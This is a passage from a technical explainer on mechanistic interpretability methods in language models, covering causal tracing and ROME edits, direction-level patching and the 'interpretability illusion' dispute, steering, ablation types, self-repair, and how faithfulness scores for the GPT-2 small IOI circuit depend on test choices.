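Meng and colleagues had supported their account with ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one middle-layer MLP, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The method worked well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero in most layers.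 The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so a successful edit at one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there. An edit may override a stored fact without changing the place where it is stored. The result doesn't refute tracing as a measurement of what a state can restore, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable method for locating information.

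Researchers have since moved away from noise. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently, and they recommended pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen property. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran their patches in both directions, and Khan and colleagues tested components on kinds of questions that they had not used to select them. Work on facts has also moved beyond single sites. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run by a set of positions and layers, and the conclusion in its title is very different from the 2022 account of retrieval as compact.

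### What a null result leaves open

If the patch at "to" after layer 5 changes nothing, the simplest explanation is that the relevant information has not reached that position yet, but several others are possible.

Later layers may undo the change. Restoring Laya's markers before layer 13 had almost no effect, because the markers then took in information from the misplaced names in the following layers. A probe could still decode the name from the marker states from layer 0 onwards, so the early states contained information about the name even though restoring them alone was not sufficient. When Khan and colleagues restored markers, names and descriptions together, they recovered at least 86% of the lead at every layer.

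The information may also be at another position, or may no longer be at this one. Replacing the states at Laya's name tokens had no effect at layer 24, although the states there had determined most of the answer at layer 12. A null result at one layer therefore can't support a claim about the whole network, and even testing every layer at one position can miss a mechanism that runs through other positions.

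Some mechanisms don't respond to a single replacement at all. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple cases, in which a component C depends on components A and B:

| How C works | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | C fails |
| C needs only one of them | C recovers | No effect |

In each case, one direction of patching finds A and the other misses it. In real models, later heads may also compensate for a loss. Model size may matter too. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' comparison, restoring the output of a single attention layer recovered up to 0.92 of the effect in the smallest models, but at most about 0.3 in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They interpret this as a sign that the mechanism is more spread out in larger models, not absent.

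The choice of metric can also hide an effect. One head in GPT-2 small makes the correct name less likely in IOI. Zhang and Nanda detected it when they measured logit difference but missed it when they measured probability, because their altered prompts had already lowered the correct name's probability to 3% and the head could barely lower it further.

In models that reason in writing, information can also reach the output through the text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes of its hidden states could identify whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on held-out states. Editing highly decodable hidden states during the reasoning gave only limited control over the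 next move. When they transplanted the written reasoning from another decision, the model's move followed the transplanted text. The weak effect of the edits alone doesn't show whether the edited states were irrelevant to the move or the model compensated by rereading its own unedited words, much as Laya's markers reread the names.

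## Changing one direction inside a layer

Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything it contains, so a changed answer doesn't show which part of the state mattered. To narrow this down, researchers change the state along a single direction and leave the rest alone. If the model then behaves as though one fact about the prompt had changed, such as which name came first, that direction may be how the model represents the fact. But a 768-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, and changing the state along some of them produces the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses without the intervention.

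### Three kinds of edit

Let *h* be the hidden state in the base run, *g* the hidden state in the donor run and *v* a vector of length 1. The dot product *v* · *h* is the component of *h* along *v*.

*Steering* adds the same vector whatever the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction while a model continued an enthusiastic film review. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. But the multiplier α can be any size, so steering can push a state far outside its usual range.

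*Replacement*, or subspace patching, gives the state the donor's component along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *g* − *v* · *h*) *v*

If the component along *v* is −3 in the base run and 5 in the donor run, the edit adds 8*v*. The components perpendicular to *v* do not change.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the direction along which replacement works best. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, because earlier methods assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and works out the answer *c* that it would give if one of its variables took the donor's value. Gradient descent then adjusts *v*, but not the model's weights, to minimise

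−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c* | base prompt, *h*′)

Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the edited model answers *c*. As with a probe, success on the training pairs is weak evidence, because DAS selects *v* for its effect on the output.

### A direction for the order of the names

GPT-2 small provides a good example of a successful edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names in IOI. They edited the state at "to" after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Their prompts came in pairs:

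- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts. If the edit changes only the recorded order, the name movers should attend to the wrong position and the model should answer "John". Copying the donor's answer can't explain that result, because it would produce "Mary".

Makelov and colleagues measured the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

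*F* = 1 − *D* patched / *D* base

This is 0% if nothing changes, 100% if the two names tie, and above 100% if the wrong name leads. Replacement along the direction learned by DAS averaged 140.7%, which takes a typical *D* of 3.5 to about −1.4. The model predicted the wrong name on 74.8% of prompts. The result fits Wang and colleagues' earlier formula, which predicts a *D* of about −1.3 when the position signal is inverted and the name signal is intact.

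The direction doesn't correspond to any word. The test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts, so an edit that favoured "John" would have failed on them. The logit lens would therefore be a poor way to find this direction, even though changing it reverses the choice.

Makelov and colleagues also found a similar direction without optimising the output. They calculated which change to the state would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Replacing the component along that direction gave an *F* of 111.5% and flipped 45.1% of the answers. The calculated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as the account of the circuit predicts. So the evidence covers the signal's source and the heads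 that read it, as well as the final answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, with similar results. Interchange accuracy for a single direction at "to" rose from about 11% before layer 8 to 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% after the layer. The attention heads in layer 8 therefore seem to add most of the signal, though some is present earlier.

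They also searched the 16 tokens before "to" together at layer 7, and the best direction reached only 3%. They conclude that the earlier tokens together don't hold the order. That conclusion is too strong, because in Wang and colleagues' account the second "John" carries a position signal that S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read, and an edit to the output of layer 7 can't affect the heads in that layer.

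### How a patch can open a new route

The same method can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues explain how with a tiny network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Unit *h*₁ varies with the input but affects nothing, so it is *disconnected*. Unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only *h*₃ carries the number to the output.

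Now take a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, and replace the component along an equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂:

*v* = (1, 1, 0) / √2

The donor's component is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2. The edit is therefore

(4/√2) *v* = (2, 2, 0)

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the edit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and are the same in *h*₂, but the edit moves both by 2. The output becomes 5, as it would if the edit had changed the stored number, but *h*₃, where the network stores that number, still holds 1. The extra 4 came through *h*₂, which is zero for every real input. Replacing *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone would have left the output unchanged.

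An MLP layer has plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and its output matrix turns them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected. Wang and colleagues found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8 on IOI, but it receives the order signal from the residual stream and its activations vary with it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in those activations and compared it with the one in the hidden state. Each cell below gives the decrease in the logit difference, then the share of answers flipped:

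| Part replaced | Hidden state after layer 8 | MLP activations in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 123.6% / 54.8% | −8% / 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% / 74.8% | 46.7% / 4.2% |
| Only its readable part | 127.5% / 63.1% | 13.5% / 0.2% |
| Only its unreadable part | 13.9% / 0.4% | 0% / 0.0% |

For the MLP, the readable part is whatever the output matrix passes on. Every part of the hidden state can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined its readable part as the 192 dimensions that the three name movers can use to compute where to attend. Without their unreadable parts, the hidden-state direction works nearly as well, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Replacing all the MLP's activations with those from the other prompt makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the edit to one direction has an effect that the full replacement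 doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such a direction only requires that the MLP's activations vary with the signal and that its output matrix can write in the right direction.

The same argument helps explain how ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it, as Hase and colleagues' results suggested it can. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the changes ROME makes to an MLP's weights closely resemble an edit to one direction of its activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit almost stopped working.

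### The reply and what remains disputed

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that activations can naturally vary along directions the next step ignores. They also argue that the proposed test would reject good explanations. In the toy network, *h*₃ is the accepted route, but its readable part is only (0, 0.4, 0.2) because the output depends on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

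This objection depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the readable part to length 1. This reduces the mismatch, because the rescaled vector gives 5 again, though they say it would make the mismatch worse. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂, so the rescaled test accepts both directions. Without rescaling, both lose more than half their effect. A network with a single output is a poor test of the method because it has only one readable direction, whereas the MLP in GPT-2 small has 768.

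Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, and they regard their own similar result of 4% as a failure to find anything. They also show that *F* can be large when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, *F* is about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects as large as the MLP direction's would change the answer. A 46.7% decrease from a typical starting *D* of 3.5 is also a large shift, unlike the decrease in Wu and colleagues' example.

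Wu and colleagues also object to the factual-recall experiments, in which DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the donor's answer, and there are no held-out facts to test it on. The IOI directions don't have this problem.

Both groups find a strong order direction in the hidden state and a weak one in the MLP, but they disagree about what the MLP direction means. It could be an artefact of the edit, or the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out cancellation in any particular MLP, but they think it unlikely in all of them. They also concede that the word "illusion" presupposes that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. In the toy network, rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the faithful one.

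Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the dormant route as one case of a wider problem, which is that edits often create states the model wouldn't produce. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, 1.41*r* from its centre. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including DAS. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate routes that are normally dormant. An edit that creates an unnatural state can still show that a direction can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

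Makelov and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. The order signal, for example, bypasses an MLP but still passes through the hidden state at "to". Editing the residual stream protects against the mistake in the MLP experiment, but it can still produce unnatural states.

### Maps that fit an untrained model

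DAS can learn more than one direction. In its general form, an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, turns the state into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of those coordinates with the donor's and applies φ⁻¹ to get back to a hidden state. If φ is a rotation and one coordinate changes, this is the replacement formula above. But the method also works with a neural network as φ, and then it can find almost anything.

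Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map φ is unrestricted, it can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof makes some technical assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different states and that every possible output has a state that produces it. Then φ can identify the exact prompts from their states and construct a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. Because the match comes from the map, it is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

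They tried this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and uses that to choose the answer. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn IOI only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own and was close to perfect only after full training.

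Claims about layers depend just as much on the kind of map used. In a small three-layer network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer, but a flexible map showed no such drop. The linear result alone might have suggested that the relevant variables were no longer there.

A powerful alignment map can overfit, just as a powerful probe can. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible map failed on IOI when the test names were absent from training, so it hadn't learned a general rule about word order. It therefore helps to choose a simple map before looking at the results, fit the same map to an untrained copy of the model, and keep the test names out of the map's training data. A linear map is reasonable if there is some reason to think the variable is linear, but it could miss a variable that the model encodes in another way. Even the linear maps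 sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

### Edits that promote a word

Some edits act only through the last part of a route that the model uses. As in direct logit attribution, a vector added to the state at "to" directly changes the logit difference in proportion to its component along *d*, the Mary-minus-John direction. Adding enough of −*d* near the end of the network therefore makes the model answer "John", even if its weights are random. This doesn't show that the model had stored an order, a pointer or anything else along that direction.

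Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed two scores that help to recognise such edits. They took 100 random SAE features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction favours most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on its list. For the *output score*, they ran the model on "In my experience," and then again with the feature's activation greatly increased:

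output score = *P* after − *P* before, where *P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*

Here *r* and *p* are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. A high output score means the edit makes the feature's words likely to come next.

Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Two examples show the difference:

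| Feature | Input score | Output score | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | At high strength, the model repeats "school" |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | At moderate strength, a fluent sentence about a girl's hair |

Arad and colleagues wanted features that are good for steering, and for that purpose "hair" is the successful case. Filtering out features with low output scores raised their steering results on an existing benchmark to roughly three times the published figures for SAEs. The gain over their own unfiltered rerun was smaller, at 1.9 times in one layer and 1.2 times in another.

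The failed example arguably matters more for claims about internal variables. "School" is a natural continuation of "primary", so the model seems to have processed the text as if the previous word had been "primary", with later layers computing what should follow. The "hair" edit mainly made words about hair more likely. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed something the model uses in later computation. The scores come from Gemma-2, and the layers at which features change roles may differ in GPT-2 small.

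### Checks on an edit

Suppose an edit at "to" makes GPT-2 small answer "John". Four checks help to show whether it changed the recorded order of the names:

- *Random directions of the same length.* Any large enough disturbance can change an answer. Tigges and colleagues replaced the component along a random direction in Pythia-1.4B and flipped 0.0% of answers on film-review templates, compared with 100% for the DAS direction. But two states usually differ very little along a random direction, so that edit was probably much smaller. A stricter control adds a random vector as long as the real edit.
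- *New candidate answers.* Apply the same edit to a prompt about Anna and Tom. If it changes the order, the model should now choose the wrong one of *those* names. If it promotes a word, "John" should become more likely although nobody called John is in the prompt. The earlier swap of "Texas" for "California" passed a test of this kind when the model answered "Sacramento".
- *Held-out templates.* Tigges and colleagues' DAS direction flipped every answer on the templates but 53.5% on real film reviews, for which they had built 460 pairs. A direction found by simple clustering fell from 72.7% to 14.8%. The template percentages are all multiples of 1/22, so that test may have used as few as 22 pairs.
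- *Downstream effects.* The name movers should turn their attention to the other name before the answer changes. An edit that only promotes "John" at the output has no reason to affect them.

The MLP direction would pass some of these checks. It worked to some extent on new names and templates, and Makelov and colleagues found that it changed the MLP's output along the direction that controls the name movers' attention. But it failed a comparison with unedited runs, in which the MLP's output along the attention-controlling direction hardly depended on the order of the names.

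## Removing components and reading the loss

Editing one direction shows whether changing a piece of information changes the answer. Ablation is a blunter test, in which a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much of the preference for Mary remains. The component is usually a head or an MLP, because removing a whole hidden state is rarely informative. Without the state at "to" after the last layer, for example, the logits would be the same for every prompt.

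The loss can greatly understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its removal, or greatly overstate it when the removal disrupts a computation unrelated to the choice being studied.

### Three ways to remove a head

A head's output on prompt *x* is the sum of its average over some reference prompts and a deviation specific to *x*:

*o*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*)

| Ablation | The output becomes | What the loss measures |
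|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How much the model depends on the head adding anything at all |
| Mean | μ | How much it depends on what the head does differently on this prompt |
| Resample | μ + δ(*x*′) | How much it matters that the head responds to *x* and not to another prompt, *x*′ |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why zero and mean ablation can give different results. Resample ablation is the corrupting form of activation patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

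The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over IOI-like prompts with three unrelated names. The next word in all of these prompts should be a name, so μ still contains any signal for predicting names in general, and the ablation tests only the choice between names. Zero ablation removes that signal too, and averaging over ordinary web text would remove much of it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the ablation partly determines the task.

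Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. Its correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, even though researchers compiled its weights from a program, which should have settled the matter. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. It looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but dispensable under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. An earlier study defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but graded three search methods based on resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues made the definition and the methods consistent, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

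### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers test whether a set of components is necessary by removing only that set, and whether it is sufficient by removing everything else. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) runs both tests on GPT-2 small.

Suppose two paths, A and B, each add 2 to the logit difference *D*, and the rest of the model favours John by a fixed amount:

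| Rest of the model | *D* with both paths | *D* with either path alone | Is A necessary for choosing Mary? | Is A sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | Yes | No |

Path A does the same thing in both rows, and removing it subtracts 2 logits each time. Whether the model's choice stays the same depends on the rest of the model. A researcher who reports only accuracy would call A irrelevant in the first row and essential in the second.

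A set of components can also be necessary for a task when few of its members are necessary individually. *Circuit Condensation* trains models so that a task depends on fewer connections. On IOI, cutting the whole resulting circuit left median accuracy at 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. But only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time.

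### A contribution of three and a loss of one

Suppose a head directly contributes 3 to *D*. The researcher removes it and *D* falls by only 1, from 3.5 to 2.5. At least two mechanisms would produce these numbers:

| Direct contribution to *D* | Takeover: before | Takeover: after | Released opposition: before | Released opposition: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Later heads that respond | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 0 |
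| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In the takeover, later heads do more of the same work once the first head is gone. In the other case, they had been cancelling part of its output and stop when there is nothing left to cancel. Researchers call both self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

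which here gives −1 − (−3) = 2.

The head's *direct effect* is 3, measured with all later components held at their original outputs, and its *total effect* is 1, measured with those components allowed to change. If the later heads were only cancelling the head's output, its net contribution to the ordinary run was 1, and the ablation measured it correctly. If they took over the head's function once it was removed, the ablation understates its role.

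### How large self-repair is, and what causes it

Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, partly because a later attention layer contributed more and partly because late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backups resulted from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still contribute in GPT-2.

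Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. One is the final normalisation. In the invented run used earlier for the logit lens, σ was 30 and *D* was 105/30 = 3.5. Removing a head that supplies 30 of the 105 should lower *D* to 75/30 = 2.5. But if the removal also shrinks σ from 30 to 27, *D* is 75/27 ≈ 2.8, although no other component has changed its output. They roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The other cause is a small number of "erasure" neurons that oppose the head in normal runs, as in the released-opposition case. Different neurons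 do this on different prompts.

Components often oppose each other even when none have been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers write partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so any opposition in its IOI circuit probably comes from particular heads.

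### New measurements on GPT-2 small

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI circuit. Removing all three name movers lowered *D* only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether that rise mattered, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered *D* by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each alone, added up. An analysis that removes one group at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both.

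To find backups, they therefore measure the effect of removing each head from the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then rank heads by the increase. The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't expose the backups. Normalisation isn't the main explanation here either, because the backups kept about 80% of their increase when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

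Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. They varied the output of two name movers gradually between its values on two prompts with the names exchanged. With λ = 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for a full swap, they fitted each later head's contribution to a line:

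contribution = constant + γλ

Seven of the ten later heads followed a straight line, all with negative γ, so their contributions rose steadily as the name movers' signal weakened. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. The strongest response came from a head that normally makes the right name less likely (γ = −0.89), and the next strongest came from a backup head (γ = −0.13).

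This is good evidence for a gradual response, but it doesn't show that released opposition explains all of it. A head that gradually takes over would also have a negative slope, and the backups' positive contribution in Gong and colleagues' intact runs suggests that some of them do take over this way. The count of seven also depends on which runs are included in the fit. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the unedited runs, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head that the edit couldn't affect did qualify.

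The same problem affects any ranking of single components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, these interactions hid some components and inflated the measured effects of others.

### States the model never visits

Removing a component can also do too much damage. Suppose one head adds 5 to a neuron's input on every IOI prompt, and another adds 3 when Mary is the right answer and −3 when John is. The neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and *D* is the neuron's output minus 5.

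| First head | *D* when Mary is right | *D* when John is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | −3 |
| Zero ablation | −2 | −5 |

The first head outputs 5 on every prompt, so its output contains no information about the names. After zero ablation, the model always chooses John, which makes the head look crucial to the choice. But the model needs the 5 only because the rest of the computation relies on it. For this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect from zero ablation, which removes a component completely, only as evidence that the model needs the component.

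Mean ablation is usually gentler, but an average may also be a value that never occurs. If a head writes 4 for one order of the names and −4 for the other, its average is 0, which it never writes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the averages of two name movers with their outputs on pairs of prompts. The average fell outside the range between the pair's two values in 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Resample ablation gives each head an output that some real prompt produces, though the combination of outputs may be one that no prompt produces. It can also push the model towards the other prompt's answer, which adds to the loss.

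The choice of ablation method can determine whether a circuit seems to work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in Pythia models kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 when everything else was mean-ablated. With zero ablation, the circuits in the larger models lost almost all their accuracy. *Circuit Condensation* used resample ablation to find circuits that complete Python documentation. Under mean ablation, one of these circuits scored 0.92 and two others scored 0.00.

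### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The 87% of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers when run alone is its faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues varied the test and kept the circuit the same:

| Change to the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
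| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place, including those the circuit omits. Testing connections can also lower the score. For the larger Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accuracy under zero ablation was 35% to 90% when the test kept the extra connections and at most 0.5% when it removed them.

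The last change concerns whether *D* is averaged over prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model's *D* is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the individual percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's *D* is close to zero, a prompt's percentage can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of prompts could span about 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

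*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's, a score of 348%. Such a circuit probably leaves out components that oppose the answer, and it misrepresents the model just as a circuit that scores well below 100% would.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict tests:

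- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence:* after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection should do more damage than removing one from a randomly added path.

They applied the three tests to six circuits. The two from compiled transformers passed all three. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of the two from toy models, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for Python documentation passed minimality. The two from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for choosing a later year than one in the prompt, failed all three tests. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the later-year circuit could be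 removed with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test is very strict, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail. A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

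The IOI circuit did better on easier tests. It was more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of its own size. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks", even though they don't meet the ideal. But removing the IOI circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when removal meant substituting activations from a prompt with altered names. This can happen because replacing every activation produces the altered prompt's output, while replacing only some can produce an output further from the original. It did not happen under zero ablation.

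### What a small, large or reversed effect supports

A small loss supports the claim that the model can do without the component under that particular ablation. To conclude that the component normally does nothing, a researcher would also have to remove likely backups or hold later components at their original outputs. The earlier ablation of the "keys" feature did neither. Self-repair interferes less with finding the most important components, because even if later components restore 70% of a 3-logit contribution, the remaining loss of 0.9 logits may still be noticeable.

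A large loss shows that the model depends on something the component supplies. If the loss is equally large under mean ablation with closely matched prompts, what the component supplies probably varies with the prompt. Measuring damage to unrelated text helps check whether the removal is specific to the task. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight heads their method had selected, predictions on unrelated text shifted by 0.14 on a standard measure of difference between distributions, compared with 0.24 when they removed random heads in place of the selected ones.

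An effect is reversed when *D* rises after the removal. The natural explanation is that the component was lowering *D*, as some heads in the IOI circuit do, but the replacement value may itself favour Mary, or normalisation may be responsible. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could respond. On some tokens, the right answer's logit rose even though the head had been adding to it. Repeating the ablation with σ held fixed would distinguish this effect of normalisation from a component that was lowering *D*.

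## When a few prompts stand in for a mechanism

GPT-2 small's forward pass involves no randomness, so one run is enough to establish, apart from rounding, how a patch or an ablation changes the logits on one prompt. But researchers usually make claims about a whole task, such as "the state at 'to' carries the order of the names", and the task includes far more prompts than anyone can run. The prompts in an experiment are a sample, so how far the result generalizes depends on how the researcher chose them.

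Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in BERT. Within one collection of text, the top sentences often had an obvious pattern, suggesting that the neuron stood for a single concept. In another collection, the top sentences for the same neuron had a different pattern. Because each collection covered only a small part of English, a reader who had seen just one could easily have been confident in a wrong interpretation.

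### What ten successes are worth

Suppose an edit works on ten prompts out of ten. If the prompts are independent draws from a population in which the edit works at rate *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *r*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes without a failure | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
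| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

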